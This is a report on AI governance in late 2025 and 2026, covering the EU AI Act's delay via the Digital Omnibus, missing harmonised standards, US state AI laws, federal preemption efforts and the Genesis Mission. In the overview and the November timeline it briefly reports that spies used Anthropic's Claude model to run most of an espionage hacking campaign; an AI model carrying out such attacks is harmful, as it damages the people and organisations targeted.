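# AI governance in November 2025: the EU Digital Omnibus, the Genesis Mission and preemption of state AI laws

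## AI law and company commitments on 1 November 2025

AI governance consists of the laws, government programmes and company policies that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. On 1 November 2025, the European Union had one general AI law, the AI Act, whose heaviest duties were due to take effect nine months later. The United States had no general federal AI statute, but some states had begun to write their own AI laws. The companies with the most capable models had published safety policies that, for the most part, only they enforced.

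Much of this came under pressure in November 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed postponing the most demanding part of the AI Act. A draft order against state AI laws leaked in Washington, and President Trump launched a federal programme to use AI in science. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that spies had used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign, and Google released a new flagship model, Gemini 3.

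### The AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do, and the European Commission describes four levels. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. It banned eight practices in November 2025, and a 2026 amendment added a ninth, on "nudification" apps. The second level is high-risk systems, which a company may sell only after it has met a long list of requirements. Transparency duties apply at the third level. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI have to make its output identifiable. Everything else, from spam filters to AI in video games, faces no new rules. The Commission says this last group includes the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU.

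The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT or Gemini. The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament added it to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The chapter regulates models by what they can do, regardless of how they are used. Every provider of such a model has transparency and copyright duties. If the model is capable or widespread enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

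The November 2025 proposal mainly concerned the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the Act's original wording, which sets out two routes by which a system can enter that tier.

One route to high-risk status under the EU AI Act is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. An example is an AI safety component in a surgical robot.

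The other route runs through use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them credit scoring, exam marking and the examination of visa applications, and a system for one of these is high-risk whether or not it sits inside a regulated product. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is the standard example. This route has exits. A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only

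- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a human has already finished,
- detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. So a tool that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, while one that scores applicants on their work history probably would not be. The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt, but it has to write down its reasoning, register the system, and give the document to the authorities if they ask. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples of systems that are and are not exempt, so in November 2025 companies with borderline systems were still guessing.

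The provider of a system in this tier needs a risk assessment, good-quality training data, activity logs, technical documentation, instructions for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and human oversight. The system also needs a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### The original timetable

An EU law can enter into force long before the application date of a duty in it, which is the day people must start obeying that duty. The AI Act had four application dates, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces from the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

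| Application date | What the original Act applied from that day |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; a duty to ensure staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance bodies; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remainder, including high-risk uses under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I |

On 1 November 2025, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied, but the high-risk duties did not. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, took effect in August 2025. The article on fines for those providers did not take effect then, and the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over them only on 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring their duties. The start dates for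 the high-risk duties have since moved to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

### Why compliance depends on harmonised standards

The Act requires "appropriate" human oversight and a "high level" of accuracy. It does not specify how many errors are too many for a CV-sorting program, or how to count them. Harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. For the AI Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

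Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a system that complies with one has a "presumption of conformity", which shifts the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If an inspector questions the CV-sorter's training data and the maker followed the data standard, the inspector must show that the system still breaks the law. Without a standard, the maker has to build its own case that the data are good enough, and it cannot know beforehand whether the authority will agree.

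In November 2025 no such standard existed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with later updates, reports that the Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, that CEN and CENELEC missed it, and that the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025 and reports that it was also missed, but JTC 21's own slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. The later date looks more plausible, because Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026, and an August 2025 deadline set in June would have been impossible to meet.

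The slides JTC 21 presented in September 2025 put the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and the Annex III duties in August 2026. Companies would have had the standards for a few weeks at best before the duties applied, and quite possibly not at all. JTC 21 attributed the delay to technical difficulty, the search for consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard before.

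In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote and hold any comments over for the next edition. The target was still the last quarter of 2026, after the duties were due to apply. A finished standard also does not carry the presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

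Later events supported the worry about timing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first AI Act standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. In late October it was still the only one. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so the CV-sorter's maker still had no standard for accuracy or human oversight.

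The lack of standards did not necessarily make the high-risk duties impossible to apply. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without a harmonised standard, and as of October 2026 the Commission had still not requested one. Providers of those models rely on a voluntary code of practice, which gives practical guidance but no presumption of conformity. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that "temporary alternative solutions" were a possibility for high-risk systems too. These might have been a poor substitute for standards for the thousands of smaller firms in the high-risk tier, which have less legal help than Google. Still, interim guidance was an option, and those who argue for delay have to explain why it would not have been enough.

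### State laws in the United States

Congress had passed no general AI statute, so the United States had no equivalent of the AI Act. Federal agencies could apply older laws on discrimination or fraud to AI, and presidents had issued executive orders, which instruct agencies but cannot repeal state laws. States had passed their own AI laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more pending. A Colorado law and a California law matter most here.

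Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, is the closer of the two to the European model. It targets "algorithmic discrimination", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines, roughly, as the use of AI that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact. Developers of high-risk systems must use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of it. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), there is a rebuttable presumption that a developer used reasonable care if it took certain steps, such as giving its customers a disclosure statement about the system. This resembles Europe's presumption of conformity, except that Colorado wrote the steps into the statute, so developers did not have to wait for a committee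 to finish them.

Deployers, including ordinary employers, also have duties. HR Dive lists a risk management programme, an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification, notice to consumers, and a public statement of which systems the deployer uses. In a special session in August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's application from 1 February to 30 June 2026, a smaller delay than the one the Commission would propose in November.

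California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses the catastrophic harm that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might cause. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 53 focuses mainly on model development, while Colorado's law also covers the use of "high-risk" systems. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

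California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The law also requires transparency reports and the reporting of critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2026, with civil penalties that the state's Attorney General enforces (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

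SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". It requires a company to tell the public how it handles danger, but does not set a level of danger at which the company must stop.

### Two federal attempts to restrain the states

AI companies that sell nationwide and their allies in Congress objected to state AI laws and wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 they tried to get it through a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the Republicans' large budget bill. The Senate version, from the committee led by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding.

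The proposed freeze on state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits an amendment by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Blackburn had argued that the freeze would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy, she and Ted Cruz had first agreed on a five-year freeze that exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting session.

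The 99 to 1 vote shows that the moratorium could not pass the Senate that night, but it is much weaker evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption on principle. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, so even Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed, there was little to gain by voting to keep the moratorium. The vote did not prevent Congress from trying again.

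Three weeks later, on 23 July, the White House returned to the idea in a strategy called "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*, by Meyer, Newby and colleagues, counts more than 90 policy suggestions in it. One of them, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025), was to keep AI-related federal funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025) read this as a revival of the moratorium, which had also used federal money to put pressure on states. But the plan was a policy statement and did not legally bind the states. It also said, as Construction Dive noted, that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not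 unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan gave no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one, so Colorado and California could each claim that their laws were prudent.

### Company safety frameworks

Several developers had meanwhile published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Typically the company names a capability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, sets a threshold, tests its new models against it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. On 1 November 2025 each company was, in practice, the enforcer of its own framework. It wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and could revise the policy. Outside enforcement was due to begin in 2026 in California and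 the EU, although developers would still write the first draft of what counts as too dangerous. From January 2026 California's Attorney General could seek penalties from a large developer that failed to publish its framework or to carry it out. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice commit to a "Safety and Security Framework". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this framework must also state who inside the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is law, and from August 2026 the AI Office could demand documents, order corrections and impose fines.

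### The events of November 2025 by date

- **13 November:** Anthropic published its report on an espionage campaign run largely by its own model.
- **18 November:** Google released Gemini 3.
- **19 November:** The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, including the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules.
- **19 November:** A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked.
- **24 November:** President Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science programme.

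## The proposal to delay the EU's high-risk AI rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before the Act's heaviest duties had taken effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 836, contains 33 amendments to the Act. An omnibus is a bill that changes many provisions at once. The amendment with the largest effect would rewrite Article 113, which sets the dates when the Act's provisions start to apply.

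### How the delay would have worked

The Commission wanted to replace the original start dates for the high-risk duties, August 2026 for Annex III uses such as recruitment and August 2027 for Annex I products, with a trigger:

1. The Commission decides that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available. These could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines.
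2. That decision starts a countdown. The duties apply six months later for Annex III and twelve months later for Annex I.
3. If the Commission takes no decision, or takes it so late that the countdown would overrun, the duties apply on a long-stop date: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The duties would therefore have applied from the end of the countdown or the long-stop date, whichever came first. A decision could only bring them forward from the long-stop date. For Annex III, that date was 2 December 2027, so a decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect, and the duties would have started even if the standards never arrived. The longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The proposal had no test for "adequate", so the Commission could have declared its own guidelines sufficient before any standard was finished.

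Such a postponement delays the duties for everyone without repealing them. A grace period gives some companies extra time, or an exemption, after the rules have started for others. The AI Act also has a grace period, in Article 111(2), which makes the delay matter for much longer than 16 months.

### A recruitment system first sold on 1 November 2027

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the duties applied. Most of these systems stay exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. The original Act had this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The Commission tied the cut-off to the new application date, so postponing the duties also enlarged the group of exempt systems.

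The table covers a hypothetical company that first sells a CV-scoring program to private employers on 1 November 2027. It includes the company's position under the law that eventually passed, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Annex III duties apply from | Position of the CV-scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Must comply from the first sale |
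| Proposal, with a decision on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | Must comply from the first sale |
| Proposal, with no decision | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |

Launching a month before the deadline gives the company an exemption that could last for years. The exemption covers a whole "type and model", so if the company lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same program to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Employers who use the program are also exempt.

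The Act's outright bans still apply to exempt systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is probably less useful for software that changes every few months than for a product with a stable design, though that depends on how strictly authorities read "significant". It also gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the product safer.

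### The other changes

The rest of the bill mostly lightened duties, but it also gave the Commission more power.

- **AI literacy.** Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to "encourage" companies to do so.
- **Registration.** A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk would no longer have to enter it in the EU database. Its duty to document its reasoning would stay.
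- **Labelling of synthetic content.** From 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI have to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The Commission proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market.
- **AI Office powers.** The Commission's AI Office would become the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed.
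- **Data for bias detection.** Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to extend this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems, and to drop the word "strictly".

On the same day, the Commission published a companion proposal, COM(2025) 837, to amend the General Data Protection Regulation and other data laws. The proposal would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. It is a separate bill, and the law adopted in July 2026 did not enact it.

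### Testing the Commission's case

The Commission argued that the original date was not justified because the standards and the national authorities were late, and applying the duties without them would raise costs too much. It also argued that its changes would not reduce protection.

The delays that the Commission cited as a reason for postponement were real, but it was responsible for part of them. The standards were missing, and the problems with them were not purely technical. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance among the hundreds of experts involved. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that several member states had still not named their enforcement bodies when the February 2026 deadline for guidance on the high-risk tier passed. The Commission missed that deadline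 itself, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note from June 2026, still describes the guidelines as a draft.

The claim about costs is plausible, since a provider that built its own case for compliance might have to redo the work once a standard came out. But the evidence for it is thin. The European Commission estimated that the proposal could save EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million, which is less than one euro per EU resident. That estimate is for the whole bill, so it does not show what keeping the original dates would have cost. The Commission's explanatory memorandum also does not quantify the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay.

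The Commission relied heavily on consultations. It received 718 responses in the spring of 2025, another 513 to a call for evidence that closed five weeks before the proposal, and 106 from a panel of small firms. It reported broad agreement that "some of the digital rules" needed simpler application, which does not imply agreement on a delay. Respondents were also self-selected, and a software company has more reason to respond than a job applicant does.

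The claim that the delay would not reduce protection is the weakest part of the case for it. The Commission reasoned that it was not changing which systems the Act regulates or what they must do, but these requirements protect nobody until they apply. If a new CV-scoring program rejected a job applicant in January 2027, the original Act would have required the program's maker to check its training data for bias and the employer to assign someone to oversee it. With the delay, the applicant could rely only on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Under Article 111(2), some systems launched during the delay may never have to meet the requirements.

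The Commission could have argued instead that the loss from a delay would be small, because duties that started in August 2026 might have changed little in practice in a country with no authority to enforce the Act. That is probably right for some countries and some duties, but it is less convincing for duties that a company can carry out without a standard, such as keeping logs or telling customers about a system's known limitations.

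The Commission published a staff working document on the expected savings and other effects, but it did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a major EU law. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and maintained that there were no options worth comparing. That claim is hard to accept, because there were several obvious options. The Commission could have proposed a shorter delay, or fixed dates, which Parliament and the Council eventually chose. It could have relied on interim guidance, much as it had for general-purpose models. Or it could have postponed the duties but left the Article 111(2) cut-off at 2 August 2026, so that systems launched in the interval would have had to comply later. Companies would then have had to pay to adapt products already on sale, and an impact assessment could have examined whether the extra protection was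 worth that cost.

### Supporters and critics

Many companies had asked for a longer delay than they got. In July 2025 executives of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and ASML, publicly called for a two-year pause. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, also asked for 24 extra months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, because the standards were coming too slowly. The Financial Times reported in early November 2025 that US technology companies and the Trump administration were pressing the Commission as well. This pressure may help explain why the Commission preferred a postponement to interim guidance, but it does not show that the case for delay was wrong, and Bitkom was right about the standards.

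Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, also welcomed the delay. They would still have to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Digital rights groups, including the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), opposed the Commission's plans as a rollback of protections that the EU had only recently enacted. The registration change illustrates their concern, because authorities could still ask for a provider's reasoning but, without a database entry, might never learn that the system existed.

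The EU's data protection authorities raised similar concerns in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simplification in general. But they advised against ending registration or relieving companies of the literacy duty, and they wanted to keep the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. They were also concerned about the delay.

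Some critics thought the bill did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the delay only gave Brussels more time. If Raposo is right, the Commission kept its promise to leave the main requirements alone but did not simplify much.

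### What Parliament and the Council adopted

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III duties would have started. If it had entered into force a week later, companies would have faced those duties while no standard had legal effect.

The European Parliament and Council kept the delay but removed the trigger, so the high-risk duties now start on the proposal's two long-stop dates, whatever the Commission decides about standards. They cited the need for legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. Under the Commission's version, a company might have learned its deadline only six months in advance, and the deadline would have depended on what the Commission considered adequate.

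Fixed dates have drawbacks, however. The duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early, so companies got the longest delay the Commission's text had allowed. And if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them. Under the law's preamble, the Commission should have support measures ready "in due time", but the preamble is not legally binding.

On most of the other points, Parliament and the Council softened the Commission's changes, often in the direction that the data protection authorities had recommended:

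- Companies keep a literacy duty, but they only have to support their staff's understanding of AI and need not guarantee any particular level of it.
- Providers must still register systems that they consider exempt, with a shorter entry.
- The wider permission to use sensitive data survived, but the "strictly necessary" test stayed. Outside the high-risk tier, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination.
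- The grace period for labelling shrank from six months to four and ended on 2 December 2026.
- The AI Office received its new role, with further exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. It can inspect premises and impose fines.

The final law is less strict than the Commission's proposal in a few places. It takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Software that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The adopted law changes which systems the Act regulates, although the Commission had promised not to do so.

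Parliament and the Council also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce either kind of material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator with good filters is therefore legal even if someone occasionally gets past them, provided that the company corrects the misuse it learns about. A user breaks the law only if they use a system in order to make such material. Some legitimate work, such as police investigations and safety testing, is exempt.

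### Progress on the standards

The standards were still behind schedule in late 2026. On 21 October, the European Parliament counted only the quality-management standard as finished, and by 5 December CEN and CENELEC had less than four weeks left to meet their own target.

That one standard took legal effect 94 days after its adoption on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's dates. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to finish the other standards by the end of August 2027 for them to have legal effect by 2 December. To give companies the six months of preparation that the Commission's trigger allowed, the two bodies would have to finish by about the end of February 2027. This is a rough estimate based on one standard, but there seems to be little time to spare.

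CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards also miss the 2027 deadline. This makes it harder to argue that interim guidance could not have worked in 2025 as an alternative to delay. The process of drafting the standards has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in late November. Some official guidance will come late even if it is on schedule, since the template for monitoring high-risk systems after their sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

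## The Genesis Mission and the draft order against state AI laws

A president can use an executive order to set priorities, tasks and deadlines for federal agencies, but not to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has given the power to preempt. The Genesis Mission depended on Congress for money, and the draft order against state AI laws needed Congress or the courts to displace any of them.

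### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge of it. The department's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. In principle, an AI agent could propose a new alloy, test it in simulation, have a robotic laboratory make it, and use the result to choose the next attempt.

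The order counts its deadlines in days from the signing, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the programme |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the available computing resources |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
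| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the President on progress, then every year |

Most of these tasks call for lists, reviews and plans, which officials can produce with the staff they have. Only the August task involves a working product, and the Secretary just has to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, "subject to available appropriations".

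The Genesis Mission order leaves the terms for company partners almost entirely to the Secretary of Energy, who has to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, vet outside users, and impose uniform cybersecurity rules. The Secretary also has to decide who owns and may sell what the programme produces, including inventions from experiments that an AI system directed. That decision could matter a great deal to a company that lends its model to a government laboratory.

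The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026) covers agreements with organisations "interested in collaborating", a fairly weak commitment. The Genesis Mission website lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the collaborators. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, six more than the minimum, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

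The Platform itself is harder to judge. *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the department first demonstrated it publicly on 29 July 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. The demonstration included a gateway to frontier models, simulation agents and laboratory datasets, but it was recorded, so it is weaker evidence than a live demonstration would be.

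By August more than 15 agencies had joined and the list of challenges had grown to 33, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The department had launched the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computing across its laboratories, and a first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it. The scientific examples were still works in progress. Researchers at Savannah River National Laboratory, for instance, hoped that AI models of the gases released when nuclear waste is turned into glass would reduce downtime. The department was still looking for contributors to a planned family of open-weight scientific models, which outsiders could download and run.

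GovCIO Media puts the participating agencies' research investment at roughly $5 billion and attributes it to the White House. The White House can propose such spending, but Congress has to approve it, and the article does not separate new money from the agencies' existing research budgets. If most of it is old money, Genesis is mainly a way of coordinating existing research, which could still be useful but would be much smaller than the Manhattan Project.

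The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promises to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade but does not define a measure of either, so the stated goal will not make the programme easier to assess. The order requires annual reports to the President on "measurable scientific advances", but does not require anyone to publish the reports.

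### The leaked draft

The other document, a six-page draft called "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked on 19 November. It was labelled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", so the President had not approved it (Macias, 2025, *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*).

On the day it leaked, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a president cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, "full stop". That is right, but the draft did not try to. As Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* points out, it invalidated no state law directly. It told federal agencies to use several different kinds of pressure, which are easy to confuse with preemption and with each other:

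| Tool | Effect on a state's AI law | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Valid federal law displaces it | Congress, or an agency that Congress has empowered |
| Moratorium | The state may not pass or enforce such laws for a fixed period | Congress |
| Lawsuit | A judge may block it if it breaks the Constitution or conflicts with federal law | The Justice Department or an affected company |
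| Funding condition | It stays in force, but the state may lose federal money | Congress, or an agency within the limits of its statutes |

A moratorium passed by Congress temporarily preempts state laws, but it need not replace them with federal rules.

The text reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO* contains six instruments:

- The Attorney General would set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
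- The Commerce Department would publish a list of objectionable state laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on the list would lose some of their money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, and other agencies would look for grants that they could withhold.
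- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs.
- White House officials would draft a preemption bill for Congress.

### Do state laws form a costly patchwork?

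The best argument for a national standard is that even one state's law can affect people in other states. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so if California regulates how a company develops that model, Texans get a model built to California's rules, although they have no vote there. The draft order said this lets the most restrictive states dictate national policy. The final order added that complying with 50 different regimes is especially hard for start-ups, which is plausible, since small firms have fewer lawyers.

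The numbers offered in support are less persuasive. The draft cited more than 1,000 state bills, but most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans, who wants federal action, puts the number enacted at 145. Neither count shows how many of these laws conflict or how many affect the same company.

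The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the total does not measure what companies spend to comply with state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

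State rules for frontier developers were also becoming more uniform. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that in December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed changes that would make the state's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, almost identical to California's SB 53. Bullock describes SB 53 as requiring safety protocols of a kind that every frontier developer already publishes. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has more force against a law like Colorado's, which also imposed duties on the many ordinary businesses that use AI.

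### Does the patchwork violate the Constitution?

To argue that the patchwork of state laws was illegal as well as costly, the draft relied partly on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had set out the argument in September 2025. It rests on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, under which a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws such as the RAISE Act burden developers across the country and are unlikely to make residents of the states that pass them much safer.

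The main obstacle to the commerce argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in tight pens, and most of the affected farms were in other states. Pork producers complained, as AI developers do now, that one large state was setting rules for the whole country, but the producers lost the case. Under Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, as Bullock summarizes it, state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Advocates of the commerce argument typically concede that the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate in this way.

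*Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, so a challenger could still ask a court to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. But *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, which served the reputation of local growers. The Court expressly distinguished that rule from safety legislation, where states have traditionally had more freedom. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to decide that New York's legislature had overestimated the law's safety benefits. Bullock thinks this is unlikely, and the argument seems sound. However, a state that exempted its own AI companies from a burdensome law would probably lose.

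### Can federal agencies displace state laws?

The problem for the two commissions is that Congress never clearly gave them this power. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to extend the Communications Act to AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made judges less willing to accept an agency's creative reading of an old statute.

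The FTC polices deception, but a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. The argument against Colorado's 2024 law would also have been weak. The law covered only differential treatment or impact that was already unlawful, so it is hard to see which false outputs it required. And if a company told its customers how it had adjusted a model's answers, the adjustment might not deceive them.

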